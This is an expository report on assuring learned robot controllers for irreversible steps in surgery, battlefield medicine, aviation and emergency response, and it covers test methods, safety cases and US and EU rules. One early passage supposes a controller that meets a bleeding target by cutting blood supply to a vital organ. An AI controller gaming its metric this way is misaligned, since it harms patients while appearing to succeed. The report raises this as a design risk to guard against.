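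A robot that names the wrong vessel in one case in ten would be unacceptable in planned surgery, but it could be tolerable for a casualty who will otherwise bleed to death, provided its mistakes seldom make matters worse. DARPA mainly measures bleeding, and a separate government study will measure how many animals survive, so a controller could meet the bleeding target by cutting off blood to an organ the animal needs. DARPA marks down designs that risk this and does not accept designs that simply keep the aorta blocked for two days.

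The testing plan uses simulators, artificial bodies, specimens and live animals, but no human subjects. A government team will run the final tests on a limited number of large animals and will not share its CT scans with the developers during testing. DARPA leaves the choice of learning method to the teams, so a controller trained on demonstrations could compete against conventional ones. Soha's *Robot y tế MASH của DARPA giúp tự khâu vết thương* reported a planned start in summer 2026. On that schedule, the first demonstration, which covers only detection, is due in mid-2027.

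A civilian programme is aimed at stroke patients, many of whom live too far from a specialist who can remove the clot. The US health research agency ARPA-H chose seven teams in August 2026 and will spend up to $175.3 million over five years, according to Endovascular Today's *ARPA-H Funding Will Support Teams to Advance Robotics Stroke Interventions* (2026). The teams must demonstrate some autonomous abilities after two years and whole procedures without a human operator after five. Neither programme has yet produced evidence about a learned controller.

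### Test courses for response robots

Robots that enter fires, collapsed buildings or nuclear plants usually have an operator at a safe distance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops tests for these robots with the standards body ASTM International. Each test measures a single ability, using an apparatus that any laboratory can build. In one driving test from NIST's *Standard Test Methods For Response Robots*, the robot drives back and forth along a 24-metre line, rounding an obstacle near each end.

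To show 80% reliability with 80% confidence, NIST requires at least 10 repetitions without a fault, 20 with one fault, or 30 with three. The three options make sense as stages for a tester who starts with 10 repetitions and continues after a fault. A robot that succeeds exactly 80% of the time would pass at one of the three stages with probability

$$0.107+0.029+0.059\approx 0.195,$$

just below the 20% that 80% confidence allows.

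This standard allows one failure in five, which suits a robot that can back up and try again. But if a mission needs five independent abilities, each 80% reliable, the robot completes it on the first attempt only 33% of the time. NIST partly addresses this by combining tests, for instance having the robot do manual tasks while standing on uneven terrain.

The score also depends on the operator. NIST has expert operators drive the robot from out of sight and earshot to measure the best the robot can do. It also freezes the robot's configuration for the whole set of tests. ASTM International's *Standard Test Methods for Evaluating Ground Response Robot Capabilities* (2025), which covers inspection with a robot's arm or camera, is explicitly for remotely operated robots. A good score under an expert is therefore no evidence of how a learned controller would perform in the same robot. Replacing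 the operator with a controller changes the configuration, so the team would have to repeat every test.

The tests could still be useful for learned controllers. SDM's *Proposed ASTM Intl Test Methods for Robots Will Support Bomb Squads* reports that the expanded set should also measure the reliability of autonomous behaviour. Recordings of expert operators on these courses would make convenient demonstrations too. But a controller trained on the standard apparatus would need testing on versions its developers had not seen, with different lighting, materials and layout.

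### The aeroplane that landed itself

Garmin's Autoland is designed to land a small aircraft when the pilot can no longer fly it. A pilot or passenger can start it with one button. According to The Air Current, it can also start by itself after the aircraft has spent some time in an automatic emergency descent, which begins when cabin pressure is abnormally low. Autoland was conventionally programmed and did not learn to land by copying pilots.

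The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified Autoland in 2020, for the Piper M600, and approves it separately for each aircraft model. FAA rules for small aeroplanes require any system failure that could cause a crash to be extremely improbable. Manufacturers show this largely by analysing how each part could fail and testing the software against written requirements, because flight tests can't measure such a low rate. A network trained on demonstrations is hard to assess this way, since nobody wrote a requirement for each thing it learned.

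Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, and Autoland landed it safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. Early reports suggested that the pilots had been incapacitated, but the operator said they had remained conscious and capable throughout, according to Aviation A2Z's *Garmin Autoland lands plane but pilots were not incapacitated* (2025). heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* reports that they had put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system on.

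So this emergency had two operators on board. In the calculation above, $d$ is close to 1 for a passenger alone with an unconscious pilot, so almost any chance of a safe landing is an improvement. With two capable pilots, as here, $d$ is close to 0 and Autoland has to be nearly as reliable as they are. The landing shows that the whole system can work outside a test, but one success in one attempt is statistically compatible with a success rate as low as 2.5%. Fliegerfaust's *Garmin Autoland system* reports that roughly 1,700 aircraft now carry Autoland, and confidence in them has to come mainly from the certification work.

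Landing is also unusually easy to rehearse. A test pilot can let the system land without touching the controls, ready to take over, and the aircraft will behave much as it would if the pilot were unconscious. Runways have known positions and lengths, and the crew can repeat the approach the same afternoon.

### What a mock-up can rehearse

Opening a valve is probably the task best suited to rehearsal on the ground. An industrial plant has drawings of its valves, so a team can build copies, vary the stiffness, fill the room with smoke and run several hundred trials. A learned controller could train on some of the copies and be tested on the others. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about damage, such as a bent handle or a pipe in the way. Someone also has to know that opening the valve is the right action before the robot starts.

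Tourniquet placement can also be repeated fairly well. DARPA wants small robots that link up around an injured limb and tighten. Military Times' *DARPA launches search for robot medics to treat battlefield casualties* (2026) describes a first phase that teams can complete in a laboratory or on a manikin, followed by tests on animals, realistic artificial bodies or cadavers with fluid pumped through their vessels. The pumped fluid makes a tourniquet that is too loose fail visibly. A robot can often correct a bad first attempt by loosening the tourniquet and trying again, since significant risk to the limb usually begins after about two hours, but the casualty loses blood in the meantime.

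Deciding whom to treat first is much harder to test. DARPA's Triage Challenge, which ended in November 2026, came close to a realistic rehearsal. *UMD's Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage…* (Herschbach, 2026) describes drones and robot dogs that searched simulated disaster sites for actors and manikins, estimated their condition and marked them on medics' tablets. The winning team and its medics found every casualty, while medics without robots found about half, according to UA.News' *W USA zespół uniwersytecki wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie agencji obronnej*. This is good evidence that the robots help people search, but not evidence about imitation learning, because no robot treated anyone by copying a medic's movements.

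The organisers of a mock disaster can score a search because they know where they put the casualties, and they can check a measured heart rate against a sensor. To score the order of treatment, they would have to know who would have lived under each possible order. An actor's script doesn't contain that information, and real records include only the outcome of the order that was used. DARPA's programme manager said that the teams' models, trained mainly in simulated conditions, still need checking on data from real trauma patients. Medics may also reasonably disagree about whether to treat one critical casualty or three less urgent ones.

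A training site has to be safe for the people who run it, so its floors are generally stronger than they look, and a controller trained there could learn that sagging floors are safe to cross. Engineers can load sample floors until they break, but this doesn't show whether a particular damaged floor will hold, because a fire may have weakened a beam that no camera can see. A team can test whether the robot retreats when the floor moves by more than a set amount, but passing that test doesn't show that the limit is right or that the floor will give any warning before it collapses.

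Loss of communication, by contrast, is easy to rehearse by switching off the radio. The winning team in the Triage Challenge used manual control for nearly 40% of each run, so losing the link could have affected much of its work. Testers should cut the link without warning at many points in the task, including halfway through a hand-over. A robot that has not yet touched the casualty can perhaps withdraw, but one that has just tightened a tourniquet should hold it in place and display the time it was applied.

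## Choosing the assurance a task needs

Most operations mix harmless steps with irreversible ones, so a team should decide how much evidence each step needs. The gallbladder controller in *SRT-H* performs 17 steps. Six place a clip and two cut a tube, while the rest grip the gallbladder or move an instrument. A missed grip delays the operation by a few seconds. If every step had to meet the standard for a cut, the team would use hundreds of specimens to test steps whose failures do little harm.

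### Five questions about a step

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone repair the harm in time? | Tens of real trials and supervised use may be enough | The team needs an upper limit on how often the harm happens |
| Can the team write the safe condition as a limit that a sensor can measure? | A guard can enforce the limit, and a proof can show that the guard works | Guards and proofs can't cover this harm |
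| Has a simulator predicted real outcomes for this step? | Simulated runs can replace some real trials | Simulated runs can only help choose controllers and find faults |
| Can the team run enough real trials? | About $3/p$ trials without harm support a claim that the rate is below $p$ | Trials can reveal a bad controller but can't show that one is safe |
| Can a competent person take over in time? | Hand-over counts as a safeguard | A person has to decide before the step begins |

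If the answer to the first question is yes, the team usually doesn't need to ask the others. If it is no, the team should go through all of them, because safeguards can be combined. For example, a force limit may rule out most tears, and trials can then deal with the remaining harm. If every answer is no, the controller shouldn't perform the step by itself unless no other help is available, as can happen with a casualty who is bleeding to death.

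A team can easily answer the first question too generously, because a repairable step can set up an irreversible one. Letting go of the gallbladder does no damage, but retracting it in the wrong direction can align the cystic duct with the common bile duct, so that the two look like one tube. A team that classes retraction as harmless should therefore have someone check the view again before the cut.

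Splitting a task into separately tested steps also increases the number of trials needed. If a team divides a 0.4% injury target equally among four risky steps, each step has a limit of 0.1% and needs about 3,000 trials instead of 748. The team can avoid this by running the risky steps together in the same operations and counting any injury as a failure.

Even so, the choice of tube and the cut are worth treating as separate steps, because specimens can provide good evidence about the cut even when there is hardly any about the choice.

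The last question depends on how well a person takes over, as well as how fast. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which drivers needed about 35 seconds to steady the steering after taking over from an automated car. Someone who grabs the controls within two seconds may therefore handle them badly for the next half minute. The guidance also warns that a person who misunderstands what the system is doing may override it while it is behaving safely, and that confusion about who is in control can cause harm.

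### Following a suture

A repairable step may need little evidence, as the thread-pulling robot of Wang and colleagues shows. In the benchmark, a person held the thread still and the robot had to find and grip it. With all 160 demonstrations, each of the four methods succeeded in 50% to 75% of its 20 attempts. Most failures were depth errors, in which the gripper stopped short of the thread or went past it.

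In the live trial, the best controller, π0, worked with a surgeon who sewed five rounds of five stitches in a silicone pad. It completed 23 of the 25 stitches but failed on the last stitch of two rounds, so only three rounds had no serious interruption. At 92% per stitch, a 20-stitch wound would have about a 19% chance of being sewn without one.

The robot did better with the surgeon than in the benchmark partly because the surgeon could move the thread a few millimetres towards the gripper, as surgeons also do for human assistants. This makes the live result more relevant to real use, but the result measures the robot and the surgeon together, and another surgeon might help less.

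A change of surroundings is a bigger concern than an occasional dropped thread. Wang and colleagues recorded every demonstration with a blue surgical drape around the pad. When they removed the drape and exposed the cluttered table, π0's success rate fell from 75% to 50%. The diffusion policy's fell from 65% to 10%, and in every failed attempt it never moved coherently towards the thread. A hospital should therefore repeat the trials in its own operating theatres, which is feasible because π0 needs less than ten seconds per attempt.

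Tearing the tissue by pulling too hard is the less repairable harm. Wang and colleagues point out that silicone can't be used to assess the pull, because it doesn't behave like tissue. A team would need a force limit on the gripper and trials on real tissue before using the robot on patients.

### Eight steps compared

The table applies the five questions to eight steps. Its last column contains the author's judgements from the evidence. No regulator or study has endorsed these judgements.

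| Step | Can the harm be repaired? | Evidence that could support it | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a suture for a surgeon | Usually. The surgeon picks up a dropped thread | A force limit, and trials on tissue in the rooms where the robot will work | The controller can act beside a surgeon |
| Holding tissue aside | A slipped grip can, but a torn vessel perhaps not | A force limit suited to the weakest likely tissue, then specimens and live animals | The controller can act, and a surgeon checks the view before any cut |
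| Placing a clip | Often, if someone notices before the cut, though the clip may already have damaged the tube | Specimen trials, with a pressure test of each clip | The controller can act once a surgeon has identified the tube |
| Cutting the duct | Not on the spot | Specimens for the movement, at one duct per trial. Nothing adequate yet for the choice of tube | The surgeon chooses the tube and releases a lock. The controller may close the scissors |
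| Firing cautery near a vessel | Often not, and a burn may stay hidden for weeks | Interlocks on the current, and live animals with long follow-up | A surgeon fires it |
| Dosing insulin | Yes, if someone notices low glucose and treats it | Dose limits, a simulator that human trials have checked, then supervised use | A controller can act, but a learned one needs its own evidence |
| Applying a tourniquet | Usually, within about two hours | A pressure limit, and trials on manikins and on cadavers with pumped fluid | The controller can act where no medic can arrive in time |
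| Entering a burning building | The robot is replaceable, but people who follow it are not | Drills for searching and retreating. Nothing shows whether a damaged floor will hold | The robot can enter. A commander decides whether people follow |

Insulin dosing is the only task in the table for which a simulator has replaced animal trials. Regulators accepted the UVA/Padova simulator for conventionally designed controllers, whose rules engineers can inspect. Developers could test a network trained to copy doctors' doses on the same virtual patients, but the network might behave strangely in situations its training data barely covered, so they would have to search for those situations deliberately.

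In the burning building, the fire service can accept losing the robot. The dangerous, irreversible step is a commander's decision to send people across a floor because the robot crossed it safely. The robot may weigh much less than a firefighter in full equipment, so its crossing is weak evidence that the floor will hold a person.

### Where a person should decide

No current method gives enough assurance for three of the choices in the table: which tube to cut when the anatomy is inflamed or unusual, whether to fire cautery beside a vessel or bile duct, and whether a damaged structure will bear people's weight. In each case the harm is irreversible, and the condition that matters can't be measured directly. Nobody has a simulator that predicts the outcome, and the dangerous cases are too rare or too varied for trials to cover.

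Surgeons sometimes choose the wrong tube too, but their injury rates are known from millions of operations, and a surgeon who can't make out the anatomy can switch to a safer procedure. No learned controller has a comparable record on patients whose anatomy has not already been dissected. This is a reason to keep a person in charge for now, though it would no longer apply if a controller achieved a lower injury rate than surgeons in a large enough trial.

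Learned systems can still help with these choices if they can only veto an action. Suppose a network that identifies ducts can block the surgeon's cut but not start one. A false alarm makes the surgeon look again, and a missed error leaves the patient no worse off than without the network, as long as the surgeon stays equally careful. Such a system needs much less evidence than one that decides where to cut.

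### Joining the evidence

An assurance case, often called a safety case, is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, together with the evidence. Engineers often draw it as a tree, with the main claim at the top, more specific claims supporting it, and evidence such as a test report at the end of each branch. Notes on the tree list the assumptions and the conditions of use. The tree helps an assessor see which claim each result supports and which claims have no support.

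The University of York has published two methods for building such cases. SACE covers the whole system, and AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers its learned components.

In SACE, a team first describes where and how the system will operate. It then lists hazardous scenarios, each combining a situation with a decision. One example from Hawkins and colleagues is an insulin pump that keeps its rate unchanged while the patient's blood sugar rises. For gallbladder removal, a scenario might be that the clips are on the common bile duct and the controller closes the scissors. The team leaves the cause of the decision out of the scenario because it has to prevent the cut whether the cause was a misleading image, an unusual duct or a software fault.

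The team also has to show that the system stays safe outside its intended conditions. The system must detect when it is leaving those conditions and have a planned response. One option is to restrict what it may do. If the insulin pump loses its link to the patient's records, it might have to keep its rate fixed until the link returns or a professional steps in. If blood blocks a surgical controller's view, the controller might keep holding tissue but be prevented from clipping or cutting.

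*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out AMLAS in six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Its worked example is a car that must recognise stop signs. The team works out from the car's braking distance that the network must detect a sign in 95% of camera frames within 80 metres. It then turns this requirement into a test score that the network must reach, and lists conditions, such as fog, glare and damaged signs, in which the network must still reach it.

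The team collects separate data for the final tests and includes more hard cases, such as fog and glare, than the car would normally meet. The team tests the network again after installing it, because the car's computer may run a compressed version that performs worse. A surgical team could follow the same stages for a network that identifies ducts, with inflammation and unusual anatomy as the hard cases.

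AMLAS fits a learned controller less well. Paterson and colleagues say it currently focuses on supervised learning for perception and prediction. Behaviour cloning is also supervised learning, but testing a controller on separate recordings, however carefully chosen, has the same weakness as the offline error. A team could use AMLAS for the duct identifier and SACE for the robot as a whole, but the evidence about the controller's movements would have to come from rollouts.

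Neither method determines how safe a controller needs to be. Hawkins and colleagues describe a British consultation on the safety standard for self-driving cars. The public could choose a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident, or the average driver as the standard, and no option won a majority. A surgical team faces the same problem when it decides whether to compare its controller with the average surgeon or with the best one available.

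### A case for cutting the duct

Suppose a manufacturer wants to claim that, in planned gallbladder removals where a surgeon confirms the tube before each cut, its controller leads to no more bile duct injuries than surgeons cause when they cut by hand. A short version of the case might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The surgeon confirms the right tube | Surgeons' injury rates | Confirming may take less attention than dissecting |
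| The scissors close on that tube and touch nothing else | About 750 cuts on specimens from several suppliers, then live animals | Patients' tissue may be scarred or inflamed |
| The scissors can't close without confirmation | A proof about the lock's code, and tests of the hardware | A mechanical fault that the proof doesn't cover |
| The confirmation expires if the tissue moves or blood hides it | Staged movement and bleeding in live animals | Slow slippage that the cameras miss |
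| If the view stays unclear, the robot withdraws and the surgeon takes over | Timed hand-overs without warning | A surgeon who is less practised than those in the test |

If an assessor is 95% sure of each of the five claims and the doubts are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 77%. In the worst case, it is 75%. More specimens would raise confidence only in the second claim.

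The surgeon's confirmation is the weakest part of the assurance. Surgeons' injury rates come from operations in which they exposed the anatomy themselves. A surgeon who sees two cleanly exposed tubes after the robot has dissected, and presses a button to confirm, may well miss an error that dissecting by hand would have revealed.

Suppose the controller sets up the wrong tube in 5% of operations (an invented figure). If surgeons stop 19 out of 20 of these errors, 0.25% of operations end in a wrong cut. That is less than the rate of about 0.36% when surgeons misidentify the anatomy themselves. If they stop only 9 out of 10, the rate is 0.5%, and the main claim is false.

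The manufacturer could measure this without operating on a patient, by showing surgeons recorded or simulated operations paused just before the cut, some with the wrong tube between the blades. About 200 scenes with the wrong tube would be enough to distinguish a 95% detection rate from a 90% one. These scenes would have to be rare among the correct ones, since people look harder when they expect mistakes. If one scene in 20 had the wrong tube, the test would need about 4,000 scenes, which the manufacturer could divide among many surgeons.

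### Confirmation bias

The usual criticism of assurance cases is that the people who write them set out to show that a system is safe, so they tend to look for evidence that agrees. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that analysts should try to show that it is unsafe. The safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, is a notorious example of the problem. A Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that those responsible for the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

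Developers can make the same mistake with a learned controller. After watching it succeed on hundreds of specimens, they may assume the remaining gaps only need documentation, and a neat diagram can make limited evidence look complete.

Defenders of assurance cases answer that someone independent should challenge each case. Both York methods include some independent checking. Paterson and colleagues require the people who verify a network to work independently of its developers, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest an independent review of the list of hazardous scenarios. A written argument also gives critics specific claims to challenge, which test reports alone do not.

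Reviewing documents is a weak form of challenge, however, because the reviewer sees only the evidence the developer collected. For duct cutting, the challengers should have the robot and a supply of specimens, and should try to make it cut the wrong tube. The manufacturer could also plant a few known flaws in the case and count how many the challengers find. If they miss most of them, their approval is weak evidence that the case is sound.

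It is still unclear how much these methods improve safety. Paterson and colleagues list uses of AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace, but these are mainly case studies showing that teams could apply it. In one, on a system for diagnosing prostate cancer, staff found a new hazard only after the system was in use. The system could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the diseased tissue. A team should therefore keep revising its safety case after the robot enters service.

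### Autonomy levels and US rules

Researchers commonly rate the autonomy of surgical robots from 0 to 5. At level 0 the surgeon controls everything, at level 1 the robot assists, and at level 2 it performs a single task by itself. A level 3 robot can also plan the task and adjust the plan, a level 4 robot can carry out a sequence of tasks, and a level 5 robot needs no surgeon. About seven of the 49 robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023 reached level 2 or 3.

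The scale measures how much the robot does without a person, not how much harm it can do. A robot that makes one cut where the surgeon points is at level 2, even though the cut cannot be undone. A robot that plans and adjusts how it holds tissue aside throughout an operation ranks higher, though most of its mistakes can be repaired. The scale has no legal force in the US, where the FDA regulates devices by their risk and intended use.

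Most surgical robots have reached the US market because their manufacturers showed that the robots were substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. A robot that chooses which tube to cut has no obvious equivalent, so it would probably need one of the more demanding routes for new kinds of device. The manufacturer would also need the FDA's permission before a trial on people, because such a robot surely poses a serious risk.

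In January 2025, the FDA published draft recommendations for devices that use AI. It asks manufacturers to describe the model and its training data, keep the test data separate, report performance for different groups of patients and plan how they will monitor the device in use. A team could meet these sensible requests with recordings alone if nobody also asked for rollouts.

Since the end of 2022, US law has let manufacturers get changes to medical devices approved in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes and how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. This could work well for retraining a controller that holds tissue or pulls thread. For one that cuts, the plan should require the manufacturer to repeat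 the specimen trials after every retraining.

### European rules and irreversible steps

In the EU, a surgical robot must comply with the Medical Device Regulation, which requires an independent body to check all but the lowest-risk devices. A device that makes its own diagnosis and treats the patient accordingly, in a closed loop, belongs to the highest risk class, and its manufacturer generally has to run clinical investigations. A robot that identifies a duct and then cuts it might well fall into this class.

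The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk AI, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to uses of AI that are listed separately. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

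Under the new law, the AI requirements for machinery will become part of the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. A robot that enters burning buildings would probably count as machinery. The arrangement for medical devices has not changed, so a surgical robot will probably have to satisfy both the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation. The European Commission can waive AI Act requirements where a product's own safety law already gives equivalent protection, and has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on combining the two.

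The narrower definition of a "safety component", one of the categories that make AI in a product high-risk, matters for learned controllers. The preamble excludes AI whose only purpose is something like convenience or automation, and a manufacturer might try to describe a surgical controller as automation. That argument should fail because, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), assistance and optimisation functions are exempt from the obligations only if their failure poses no risk to health or safety.

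A grace period also applies. If a manufacturer sells even one unit of a model before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Retraining a controller could count as a significant change, so the grace period may give manufacturers a reason to leave a known weakness uncorrected.

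The EU's Medical Device Regulation and AI Act both mention irreversible harm, but neither applies the idea to single steps. The Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs medical decisions in the highest class if those decisions could cause death or an irreversible decline in health. Under the AI Act, the Commission must consider how easily an outcome can be reversed before it adds uses to the high-risk list. In the US, manufacturers must report injuries that cause permanent damage, but only after they happen.

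The AI Act also requires that a person be able to halt a high-risk system in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. This protects a patient during a slow retraction, but not once the scissors have started to close.

As of late 2026, no US or EU rule appears to require stronger evidence for an irreversible step than for the other steps of the same operation. Regulators could ask for such evidence under their existing powers, because manufacturers in both jurisdictions already have to analyse the risks of their devices and show how they control them.
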